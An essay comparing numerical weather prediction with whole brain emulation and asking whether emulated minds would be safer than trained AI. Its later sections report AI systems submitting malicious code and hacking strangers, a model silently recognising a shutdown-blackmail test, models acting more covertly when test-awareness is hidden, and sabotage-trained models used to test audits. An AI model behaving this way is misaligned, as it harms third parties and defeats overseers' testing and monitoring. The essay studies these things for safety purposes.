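Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that meteorologists should measure the present state of the atmosphere and use the laws of physics to calculate what it would do next. These laws cover the motion of air on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and how a gas's pressure depends on its temperature and density. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how this method became practical.

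Because nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole atmosphere, a computer divides the air into a grid of cells and calculates each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. One version of the model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has cells about 9 kilometres wide, more than 900 million grid points and time steps of seven and a half minutes. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times as much computing.

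Many clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, but they still warm it, cool it and drop rain. Forecasters estimate these effects from the cell's average temperature, moisture and wind, using formulas called parameterisations.

The calculation also needs a starting state for every cell, but instruments cover only some of them. ECMWF uses about ten million observations a day, many of them from satellites. An earlier forecast supplies a first guess for the whole grid. A program then adjusts this guess until a model run over several hours matches the observations from those hours as closely as possible, with more weight on the reliable ones. Meteorologists call this data assimilation.

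Because the starting state is never exactly right, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different states. They also vary the approximations inside it. If 35 of 50 runs produce rain in London on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 70 per cent. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) points out that small errors occasionally ruin a forecast much sooner than usual. When the runs quickly spread apart, forecasters know this may be happening.

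Finally, forecasters compare each forecast with what happened. In February 2014, for example, a six-day forecast misplaced a pattern of high and low pressure over Europe. Meteorologists traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. When they reran the forecast but kept that region close to the observed weather, the error over Europe fell by about half.

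Forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period. Each extra day therefore came with about a hundred times as much computing, as well as better observations and better science. Lee was right that faster computers alone had not extended forecasts very far. But the gains were valuable, and by 2016, five-day forecasts of the paths of Atlantic hurricanes were more accurate than two-day forecasts in 1990.

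### The same steps for a brain

The equations for a neuron are more like a forecaster's parameterisations than like the laws of physics. They summarise the effects of vast numbers of molecules in a few quantities, such as a voltage and a threshold. Meteorologists can test their formulas for clouds against a much finer simulation of a small area, because they know the physics it should follow. Neuroscientists can also build a finer model of a neuron, but it needs more values that nobody has measured and that differ between cells.

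Measuring the present state is also harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by tracking the calcium that enters active cells, and several thousand with electrodes. Nobody has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. A scan of dead tissue does not show what the neurons were doing.

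A forecaster who started from a rough guess at today's wind would get tomorrow's weather wrong, but a missing record of the brain's activity may do less harm to an emulation. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient can wake with memories intact. Long-term memories and habits must therefore depend on something more durable than the current pattern of firing. If a scan captured whatever stores them, the team could perhaps start the emulation from a rough guess at a sleeping brain's activity and let it settle.

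| Part of the task | Weather | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Known physics, with approximations for small scales | Approximations throughout, with different values for different cells |
| Present state | About ten million observations a day | Structure from dead tissue, without the activity |
| Small scales | Clouds and turbulence affect the larger flow | Chemistry inside cells affects firing, but nobody knows how much of it matters |
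| Size of the model | More than 900 million grid points | About 170 trillion synapses |
| Tests | Every day, all over the world | None yet on a human emulation |

Bauer and colleagues write in their abstract that global forecasting is computationally "comparable to the simulation of the human brain", but they give no calculation. The comparison is reasonable for some models of a brain and badly wrong for others. Bauer and colleagues put the speed of the computers that forecasters used in 2015 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate of what it would take to do the brain's tasks by any method. The detailed frozen emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe would need about 300 times that speed, even if the program updated synapses only when signals arrived. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical model would need ten million times the speed of the 2015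 computers.

Forecasters have had far more chances to find their mistakes than brain emulation researchers have. A centre that issues two forecasts a day can check about 730 a year, each against measurements from around the world. Scanning a brain destroys it, so a team can compare the emulation only with recordings made before the scan.

Neuroscientists have one advantage in that they can run controlled experiments. They can show an animal the same stripes a hundred times, or switch off one type of cell and see what changes. Meteorologists can't do this with a storm. According to an essay in The Transmitter, an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice on a hurricane in 1947, and the storm turned and hit Georgia. Nobody could rerun the hurricane without the ice to find out whether it would have turned anyway.

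### Lorenz's limit

Small errors in the starting state grow. If an error doubles every d days, then making it k times smaller at the start extends the forecast by

gain = d · log₂ k

where log₂ k is the number of doublings that multiply something by k. With a doubling time of two days, a tenfold cut in the starting error buys 2 × 3.32, or about 6.6 days. By this formula no limit is final, since forecasters could always gain another 6.6 days by making their measurements ten times better again.

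The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982) recalled that his first systematic study of error growth, in 1965, used a model atmosphere of only 28 numbers. Small errors doubled in about four days, so cutting the initial error tenfold would extend the forecast range by 13 days. He concluded that good one-week forecasts should be possible but that one-month forecasts were impossible. The familiar two-week limit comes from another 1960s study, led by Jule Charney, which found a doubling time of five days. Later, more realistic models gave shorter doubling times, mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 days.

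Testing a tenfold cut in starting error in a modern model gives a better estimate of how much it would extend forecasts. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran ECMWF's model from six dates in 2015 and 2016. For each date they made ten runs whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty, and ten whose differences were a tenth of that size. The smaller differences took three to four days to grow as large as the larger ones had been at the start. A tenfold cut therefore adds about three and a half days instead of 6.6, which corresponds to an average doubling time of just over one day.

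One of these forecasts started on 24 December 2015 and ran to 8 January, when northern Europe was unusually cold. The main run did not predict the cold. A second run, whose starting state differed from the first by a tenth of the real uncertainty, predicted slightly warmer than normal weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. By 8 January, the two runs differed about as much as the weather on two randomly chosen January days.

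Errors behave this way because they grow faster at small scales. A tiny error may first change which clouds produce rain, then alter a storm, and finally shift the weather across a continent. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth with the equation

dε/dt = (a·ε + b) · (1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, so a value of 1 means the forecast is no better than a random guess. The rate a describes how fast errors grow in large weather systems. The term b describes errors that spread upwards from small scales, and it makes ε grow even when ε is almost zero.

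The following table shows how long ε takes to reach one half when a = 0.5 and b = 0.001 per day. These illustrative values reproduce a gain of three and a half days.

| Starting error | ε at the start | Days with b = 0.001 | Days with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About today's | 0.01 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Ten times smaller | 0.0001 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| Ten thousand times smaller | 10⁻¹⁰ | 12.4 | 46.1 |

The first improvement is useful, but the second extends the forecast by only a couple of hours. Without b, the second would extend it by four weeks. Researchers call this the real butterfly effect. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which better measurements always extend the forecast.

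Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days and the ultimate limit at about two weeks. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists earlier estimates of the limit, from 7 to 15 days. The limit also depends on what people want to predict. In Zhang's simulations, wind patterns less than 200 kilometres across became unpredictable within three days, and those under 1,000 kilometres within ten days. Bauer and colleagues give a limit of about a month for large-scale patterns and a season for unusual patterns in the global circulation.

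### One extra spike

A brain also amplifies small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) made a single neuron fire one extra spike in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They calculated from their recordings that one extra spike causes about 28 more in the cells that receive it.

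If each of those spikes caused another 28, the fifth round would contain about 17 million spikes, more than the number of neurons in a mouse's cortex. At 10 milliseconds per round, it would arrive within 50 milliseconds. Inhibitory neurons prevent this growth, but the disturbance can still change which cells fire and when. London and colleagues estimated that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. This is a lot of noise, since a typical neuron at rest fires after a rise of some 15 to 20 millivolts. The researchers concluded that the cortex probably carries most of its information in how often neurons fire, and much less in the exact timing of spikes.

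Experiments on mice suggest that some circuits are much more precise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the same whisker area while mice felt for objects (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as theoretically possible. Some variation is unavoidable when the average isn't a whole number, because a cell can't fire half a spike.

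The Blue Brain project's detailed model of rat cortex included the randomness of real synapses, which sometimes fail to release their chemical when a signal arrives. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) found that this randomness made runs of the model diverge rapidly, but that a weak signal from the senses could briefly overcome the chaos and make the cells fire at reliable times.

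The equations for the neurons affect the result as well. Take two copies of a neuron that stores charge and leaks it, give both the same input, and start them with slightly different voltages. Until one of them fires, the difference shrinks as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(−t/τ)

If τ is 20 milliseconds, a difference of one millivolt shrinks to less than a hundredth of a millivolt in a tenth of a second. *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks Under Poisson Drive* proves that in a common type of network a sufficiently small difference leaves the order of spikes unchanged, so the network is not chaotic in the strict sense. This doesn't contradict London's result, because an extra spike is not a very small difference. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Single cell dynamics determine strength of chaos in collective network dynamics*, showed that in another kind of network the chaos is much weaker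 if each neuron begins its spikes more abruptly, as real cortical neurons do. Choosing the wrong neuron model could therefore make an emulation much more or much less chaotic than the original brain.

Synapses are partly random, so however good the scan, the timing of many spikes in an emulation will probably differ from the original brain's within a second. The emulation might still think well. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* (2015) describes a simulated network in which individual spikes varied greatly but the representation of the input stayed stable.

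### Weather models that learn

In 2023 Google DeepMind and Huawei published GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, neural networks that forecast the weather without solving the equations of physics. Each takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it some hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. Their developers trained them on about forty years of past weather. Critics had estimated that learning to forecast from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records.

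*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres are starting to use them. Researchers also train networks to imitate physics models. *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI* (Merket, 2026) describes one at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research that runs about 350 times faster than the model it imitates and can simulate 480 years of weather in a day.

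The learned models don't show the real butterfly effect. Their errors grow at the same steady rate however small they start. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this is why the models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so a network learns the average influence of clouds on large weather systems without learning how errors in the clouds multiply.

One test used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, whose small errors grew much faster. This test alone isn't conclusive, because one-hour steps also require 24 times as many predictions, each of which can add errors. A simpler system with 8 slow quantities and 256 fast ones gave clearer evidence. A network given all the quantities at the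 finest time steps forecast the slow ones about seven times worse than a network given only the slow ones at longer intervals.

The atmosphere lacks the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation needed, yet a coarse model can forecast its large patterns better than a finer one. A useful simulation of a brain might therefore be possible without scale separation and without most of the brain's detail, though an emulation in the strict sense might not be.

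But accurate forecasts do not show that a model works as the real system does. Hassanzadeh's team also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and these could reconstruct the previous six and a half days with useful accuracy. A physics model run in reverse fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and undoing them magnifies every small error. Learned models also do badly on extreme weather unlike anything in their training data, and a brain emulation might have the same weakness in new situations.

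The networks still depended on physics. Their training data come mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which fills the gaps between observations by running a physics-based model. Developers could train a network in a few weeks because meteorologists had spent decades on equations, satellites and data assimilation. Neuroscientists have no comparable reconstruction of any brain's activity.

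### Half a minute of a fish's brain

WeatherBench, a public dataset with agreed scoring, helped researchers compare and improve learned weather models. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), from Google and several partners, follows its example for brain activity. The researchers chose a six-day-old zebrafish because it is transparent, so a microscope can image nearly every neuron while the animal is alive. They held its head still, let it move its tail, and showed it moving patterns and flashes of light for about two hours. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, with one image every 0.9 seconds.

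A competing model receives either the last four images or the last 256 and must predict each neuron's activity for the next 32, or about half a minute. Its score is the average size of its errors. Lueckmann and colleagues compared several models with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same stage of the same stimulus earlier in the recording.

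Most of the models beat the simple rules, but not always. With only four images, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second rule at the end of the half minute. With 256 images, four different models did about equally well, including one that predicts each neuron from its own past alone. Since neurons affect each other, the more elaborate models probably failed to use much of the information in the recording.

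These results fall well short of what happened in weather forecasting, where learned models overtook physics models refined over decades. The fish benchmark had no such established model to beat. It is also unclear how much better models could do, because brains are partly random and even a perfect model would make errors of unknown size.

The comparison slightly favors weather forecasting, which has more data to learn from. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals gives about 58,000 states, while the fish recording has only 7,879 images, and successive images are much alike. The microscope also measured calcium, which rises and falls too slowly to show separate spikes. More data may improve predictions of the fish's brain activity, and so may a map of its wiring. The same team later scanned this fish's brain with an electron microscope and is reconstructing its connectome. Researchers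 will then be able to test, for the first time in a whole vertebrate brain, whether knowing an animal's own wiring improves predictions of its activity.

### Which errors would spoil a copy

Errors in the starting state and errors in the model have very different effects. A one-line formula can show this. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with

r · x · (1 − x)

With r = 4, the sequence is chaotic. If one person starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001, their numbers are unrelated after about twenty steps, but in the long run both sequences average 0.5 and spend the same share of the time in every part of the range. A model error of about 4 per cent changes the kind of behaviour, not just the path. If a third person mistakenly uses r = 3.83, the sequence soon settles into a repeating cycle of three values, roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96.

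A brain's starting state is its current voltages and chemicals. Its wiring, the strengths of its synapses and the rules for its cells are mostly parameters, like r. One expert in The Transmitter's essay makes a similar point about Lorenz's best-known chaotic equations, which have three variables and three fixed parameters. Changing the parameters can remove the chaos. The expert thinks some of the brain's slower chemical signals work by altering such parameters, and so guide fast activity without controlling it directly.

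In this objection, Lee conflated these two kinds of error. An error in a neuron's starting voltage will grow until nobody can predict which cells will fire, but the emulation can keep the original's habits, as a climate outlasts any particular storm. An error in the strength of a synapse can do harm without growing, because it affects every signal that passes through.

Unlike storms, brains also have ways of keeping their activity within bounds. Inhibition balances excitation within a fraction of a second, and over hours and days neurons adjust how easily they fire. Another contributor to the essay, who studies the nerve circuits of crabs and lobsters, says these animals cope with temperature swings of more than 20 degrees. A third, Kanaka Rajan, describes evidence that circuits reduce their own chaos when an animal pays attention to something. These mechanisms would help an emulation too,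 but only if its makers reproduced them correctly.

Meteorologists have found it difficult to tell errors in the starting state from errors in the model, even with far better data than brain researchers have. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took 732 GraphCast forecasts for 2020 and used the weather that followed to adjust each starting state until the forecast fitted. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and a smaller set of forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days. The method can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because it requires knowing that weather in advance. When they gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21 per cent at best, so part of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

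In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted GraphCast's weights instead of the starting states, and the forecasts improved by about as much. They therefore could not tell from a good fit whether the weights or the starting states had been wrong. They got further by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and the second model. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

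A team that tunes an emulation to recordings would face a worse version of the same problem. Two wrong settings can cancel out and still fit the recordings, as in the example of the lobster's neurons. Modellers could use the same remedy and test each set of synapse strengths in a second, independently built model. But this would be harder than it was for Vonich and Hakim, who had two good models of the atmosphere, because nobody yet has even one good model of a whole brain.

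The comparison with climate also fails once an emulation can learn, because a single conversation can change a person's career, while a single storm has hardly any effect on the climate ten years later. If random activity leads an emulation to say something its original would not have said, the two may form different memories, and their synapses will change in different ways. After some years they could differ in character as well as in what they are doing at a given moment. Two perfect copies of the same brain would also drift apart, so this would not mean that the copy was bad. But tests of whether an emulation resembles its original would be most informative soon after the scan.

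## Whether a copied mind would be safer and more predictable than a built one

A team that ran a working emulation of a woman its members knew well would no longer face project risk, but it would still face outcome risk, because the emulation could do harm. Supporters of emulation think it would be less dangerous than AI built from scratch. They expect a copied person to want what people usually want, and they think people are fairly good at predicting each other.

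### Starting with human motives

A faithful copy of a person's mind would have that person's motives. If the person was kind, the copy would be too, and nobody would have to define kindness or train a machine to have it.

Language models learn a lot about human values from text, but a system can know what people value without acting on it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario many times. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. People also do things they know to be wrong, but most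 are less willing to hurt a stranger once they know the stranger is real.

People have also had much more practice judging each other than judging machines. Someone who has worked with the woman for twenty years can guess what she would do in a situation she has never faced, because he knows what she cares about. He also knows the usual reasons people go wrong, such as greed, fear and wounded pride.

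Shulman and Salamon therefore proposed copying people who work on AI safety. *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* (John, 2016) explains that these emulated researchers would solve the safety problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, before anyone built it. They could work in large numbers and perhaps faster than people, but at $40,000 an hour each, running a hundred of them continuously would cost $35 billion a year.

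John's main worry is whose brain to use, since everyone has flaws in their reasoning. He mentions his own bipolar disorder as a reason not to put him in charge of the world. Copying makes the choice more important, because all the copies of one researcher have her blind spots. Suppose a competent reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw in a safety plan. If five different people review the plan independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is

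0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

or about one in 400. If the reviewers are five copies of the same woman and the flaw is one she tends to overlook, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. A hidden grudge or a weakness for flattery would be copied along with everything else. Copies of a single AI model have the same drawback.

### Errors that act like a drug or an illness

Hanson would accept emulations that behaved like people on mild drugs, since such people can do most jobs. That standard is too low for someone who supervises a dangerous AI, because a drug can change what people do with their intelligence while leaving it largely intact. Some patients who take dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively, though they had shown little interest in gambling before. An emulation whose synapses responded slightly too strongly to dopamine might develop a similar problem and still do well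 on an intelligence test.

Large errors are less of a safety problem, because nobody would give responsibility to an emulation that couldn't speak or had constant seizures. Errors that leave it capable and plausible are more dangerous. Faults in the update rules are especially hard to catch, since the copy might behave normally for its first week and change over the following months.

The team could not compare the copy with the living original, because current scanning methods require a dead brain. The woman's family and colleagues could question the copy, but if she seemed cold or anxious, they would have to decide whether the scan had gone wrong or she was reacting as anyone might to waking up as software.

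If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, there will be no family or colleagues to ask. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine such a case in 2080, when a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across their brains, and at first her thinking is barely coherent. OpenMind adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years before her thoughts resemble those of someone dreaming or psychotic. It takes another million or so before she thinks clearly. Bradley and Saad are philosophers and do not offer this as a forecast. Still, a mind with Emma's history would be human only in its architecture, so experience with ordinary people would be a poor guide to it.

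### What power and speed might do to a sane person

Even a perfect copy would lead a life that nobody has led before. Emulations may not run much faster than people at first, but if one ran ten times as fast, a minute's wait for a colleague's answer would feel like ten minutes to her, and a two-day weekend would feel like nearly three weeks. She might spend most of her time with copies of herself. She would also know that somebody else owned the computers she ran on and could switch her off, which she might reasonably resent.

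The people we have experience judging grow old, need each other's help and can be punished. An emulation that could copy itself might escape some of these limits. Tacitus describes the young Nero as governing tolerably well while two advisers restrained him and much worse after they were gone, so anyone who judged him by his first years would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky's warning against judging an AI while it is weak seems to apply to people too.

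Even in ordinary circumstances, people are worse at spotting untrustworthy people than they would like to be. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1985, passed two lie detector tests before his arrest in 1994. The CIA had known him for decades and had good reason to examine him closely.

Some supporters of emulation also want to enlarge a copied mind in stages until it is more intelligent than any human but still has human values. That would change the brain far more than a dose of medicine does. People's characters sometimes change after a brain injury, and nobody knows how they would change after a large improvement.

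### Seeing every neuron

Because an emulation is software, its owners could pause it, copy it, run it again from the same point and read the voltage of every simulated neuron, none of which they could do with a living person. They could tell what it was thinking from those voltages only if they knew how to interpret them.

Researchers have had this kind of access to trained networks from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why it did not make the networks readable. At first researchers looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and were disappointed. In 2023 they had more success with combinations. In a simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. The number of possible pairs among n neurons is

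n(n − 1) / 2

so 10,000 neurons have about 50 million pairs. Researchers set smaller networks to cataloguing the combinations, but different teams produced different catalogues of the same model. A combination that had seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text with no connection to religion.

Cammarata blames much of this trouble on the design of early networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons. If this holds more widely, people who build AI can choose designs that are easier to interpret, while people who copy a brain have to keep the brain's design.

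### Byrnes's inversion

Yudkowsky thought that a mind was safer if its makers understood it. Byrnes argues nearly the opposite about emulations. He asks readers to imagine a huge file that perfectly simulates one very clever and kind adult. Nobody knows how the file works, and random changes mostly just break it, so its owners can only run it. They could run many copies of this person at high speed and let the copies take their time over making AI safe.

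A team that had reverse-engineered the brain could do the same with its own emulation, but it could also redesign the mind. Byrnes's examples are a cortex with ten times as many neurons, and a mind with a single drive to maximise a company's share price in place of the normal human drives. A careful team might not try such experiments, but other people would if it published its results, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could keep the results secret for long. Understanding how the brain works would therefore let more people build a dangerous mind.

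Byrnes doubts that anyone can make the safer kind of copy without reverse-engineering the brain first. One of his readers suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain and disguise the workings of the finished copy, then deleting the AI. This would protect against misuse only if nobody had kept the AI's notes.

A mind that nobody understands may also be easier to alter than Byrnes suggests. Developers of trained AI have enlarged their models for years without understanding them, because they have a training algorithm and can measure whether each change helped. The owner of an opaque emulation would have no such algorithm, but could proceed by trial and error, as OpenMind does with Emma. Suppose one random change in 1,000 makes the emulation 2 per cent better at some task, and a one-hour test is enough to notice. Doubling its performance takes 35 improvements, because

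1.02³⁵ ≈ 2

and so about 35,000 hours of testing. At $40,000 an hour, that comes to $1.4 billion. Real tests would probably have to be longer to detect such small gains, and the improvements might not add up so neatly. But a cost of this order would not stop a large AI company. Nor does anyone need to understand an emulation to make a thousand copies of it, which together might have a good deal of power.

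Byrnes's argument is most convincing when applied to publishing the brain's learning algorithm. Anyone who reads it can use it to build brain-like AI without scanning anybody, whereas stealing an opaque copy yields only one person's mind.

### How well people can inspect present AI

Trained AI combines the drawbacks of Byrnes's two cases, since its developers can alter it freely but only partly understand it. Lindsey reports that his team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses such translation to help monitor its models, though he says it is not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for it is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less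 useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, learns to describe in words a list of numbers, h, recorded inside the model. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to work out the numbers. The team trains both copies together so that

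R(V(h)) ≈ h

If V leaves out something important, R has less information and makes larger errors. But the training doesn't directly reward V for descriptions that are true or easy to read, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

They used the translator on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and did not mention that it might be in a test. But the translator's description of the model's internal activity included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translator found signs that the model recognised a test more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most of them the model hardly ever said so.

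OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, edited the written reasoning of earlier models to check whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed their remarks about being tested, and fewer when the researchers added such remarks.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to estimate how dangerous its models are overall. The report covers three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on LessWrong. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low as of July 2026.

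METR, the evaluation organisation, published a review of that judgement in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it may rise as they improve.

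Even after an incident, developers may struggle to say why a model acted as it did. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company. According to one, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim. Anthropic had the model's weights and a large interpretability team, so it was much better equipped to investigate than an employer who wants to know why an employee stole.

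### Tests nobody could fairly run on a person

Developers can test an AI in ways that would be cruel or impossible with a person. They can start the same conversation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and they can practise on models deliberately trained to behave badly. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company and then tested whether its audits would catch them. To do the same with emulations, a team would have to copy a decent person's mind and manipulate the copy until it became a saboteur.

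Repeated testing matters because rare failures are the hardest to find. If a mind would abuse its position at one opportunity in every 1,000, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

0.999ⁿ

This falls to 5 per cent only after about 3,000 tests. Running them all would cost $600 to $1,800 for an AI that uses 20,000 tokens per test, at $10 to $30 per million tokens, and $60 million for an emulation that spends half an hour on each. The emulation's tests would also not be independent if she remembered earlier ones, so the team would have to erase her memory about 3,000 times and convince her each time that the opportunity was real.

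OpenMind treats Emma in much this way. It makes her believe she has escaped, and gives her fake opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company probably wrongs her, including deception, secret surveillance, confinement, brainwashing and the destruction of her copies. They reject self-defence as an excuse because OpenMind created the danger. They also doubt that the company could make up for the harm by giving her a pleasant life afterwards. A man who punches a colleague has still wronged her, even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. Happiness for the final Emma would also do nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

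Consent could remove some of these objections. A volunteer could agree before her scan that the team might deceive her copy at unannounced times, much as many office workers know that their employer will occasionally send them fake scam emails to see who clicks. But the copy might change her mind, and volunteers in medical research are normally free to withdraw. Bradley and Saad also point out that Emma's agreement would mean little if OpenMind had obtained it by first deceiving and reshaping her. A copy who remembered consenting to fake emergencies might also treat a real one as a test.

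Bradley and Saad raise the same ten challenges for advanced successors of today's AI, if those systems merit moral consideration. If present models already do, some of the tests developers run on them may be morally wrong too. An accurate emulation's claim to moral consideration would be harder to dismiss, because it would have the same abilities as a person and, on many theories, the same capacity to suffer. Less accurate copies need more testing, but testing becomes harder to justify as accuracy improves.

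### Knowing a person and reading a machine

A simple calculation shows how these two kinds of evidence combine. Let b be the chance, before any testing, that a mind has dangerous motives, and c the share of dangerous minds that testing would catch. If safe minds always pass, the chance that a mind which has passed is dangerous anyway is

b(1 − c) / (1 − bc)

Familiarity with people is a reason to give an emulation a low b. Inspection and repeated testing raise c. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

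| Case | Dangerous before testing | Share that testing catches | Dangerous after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted person, perfect copy | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Trusted person, copied with small errors | 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Trained AI, thorough inspection | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Trained AI that recognises tests | 20% | 50% | 11% |

On these figures, the perfect copy is the safest of the four, but a well-inspected AI is safer than a slightly faulty copy. The comparison therefore depends on how much copying changes a person and how often an AI can tell that it is being tested. Nobody has evidence about the effects of copying, because there are no human emulations. The evidence about testing is not very reassuring, since Opus 4.6 recognised some of its tests without saying so.

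An accurate copy of a well-known person, doing ordinary work at ordinary speed, would probably have more predictable motives than any present AI. Supporters usually make a broader claim than this. It does not cover a generic emulation, an enlarged one, or a thousand copies with control over something important. In these cases people would have to rely on inspection, which is currently more advanced for AI.

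Inspection also has more room to improve than judging character, which people have always done and are unlikely to get much better at soon. A few years ago, researchers had no working translator for a large model's internal activity. An emulation's makers might eventually adapt the technique, which would let them monitor a volunteer with her consent and without deceiving her. They could not copy it directly, because Fraser-Taliente's translator starts as a copy of a model that already works in text. A translator for a brain would probably have to learn from many hours of simulated activity matched with the emulation's own reports of what she was thinking, and those reports would be least trustworthy in the most important cases.

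## Which route arrives first and whether the order matters

Emulated researchers could help make advanced AI safe only if somebody emulated them in time, and on current forecasts nobody will. Some people therefore want to speed up emulation, while others think trying to would do more harm than good.

### Two timetables

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a young fish's, could arrive between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the delays he allows for could push the first human one as late as the 2090s.

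AI built from scratch is much further along than brain emulation. By September 2026 it had solved a mathematical problem of a kind that researchers had not expected AI to solve until the 2050s. Whether it already counts as human-level depends on the definition, because it still fails at some tasks that most people find easy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It also suggests that everyone who has thought about the question expects human-level AI to arrive before emulation. Most forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, so the gap may be even wider.

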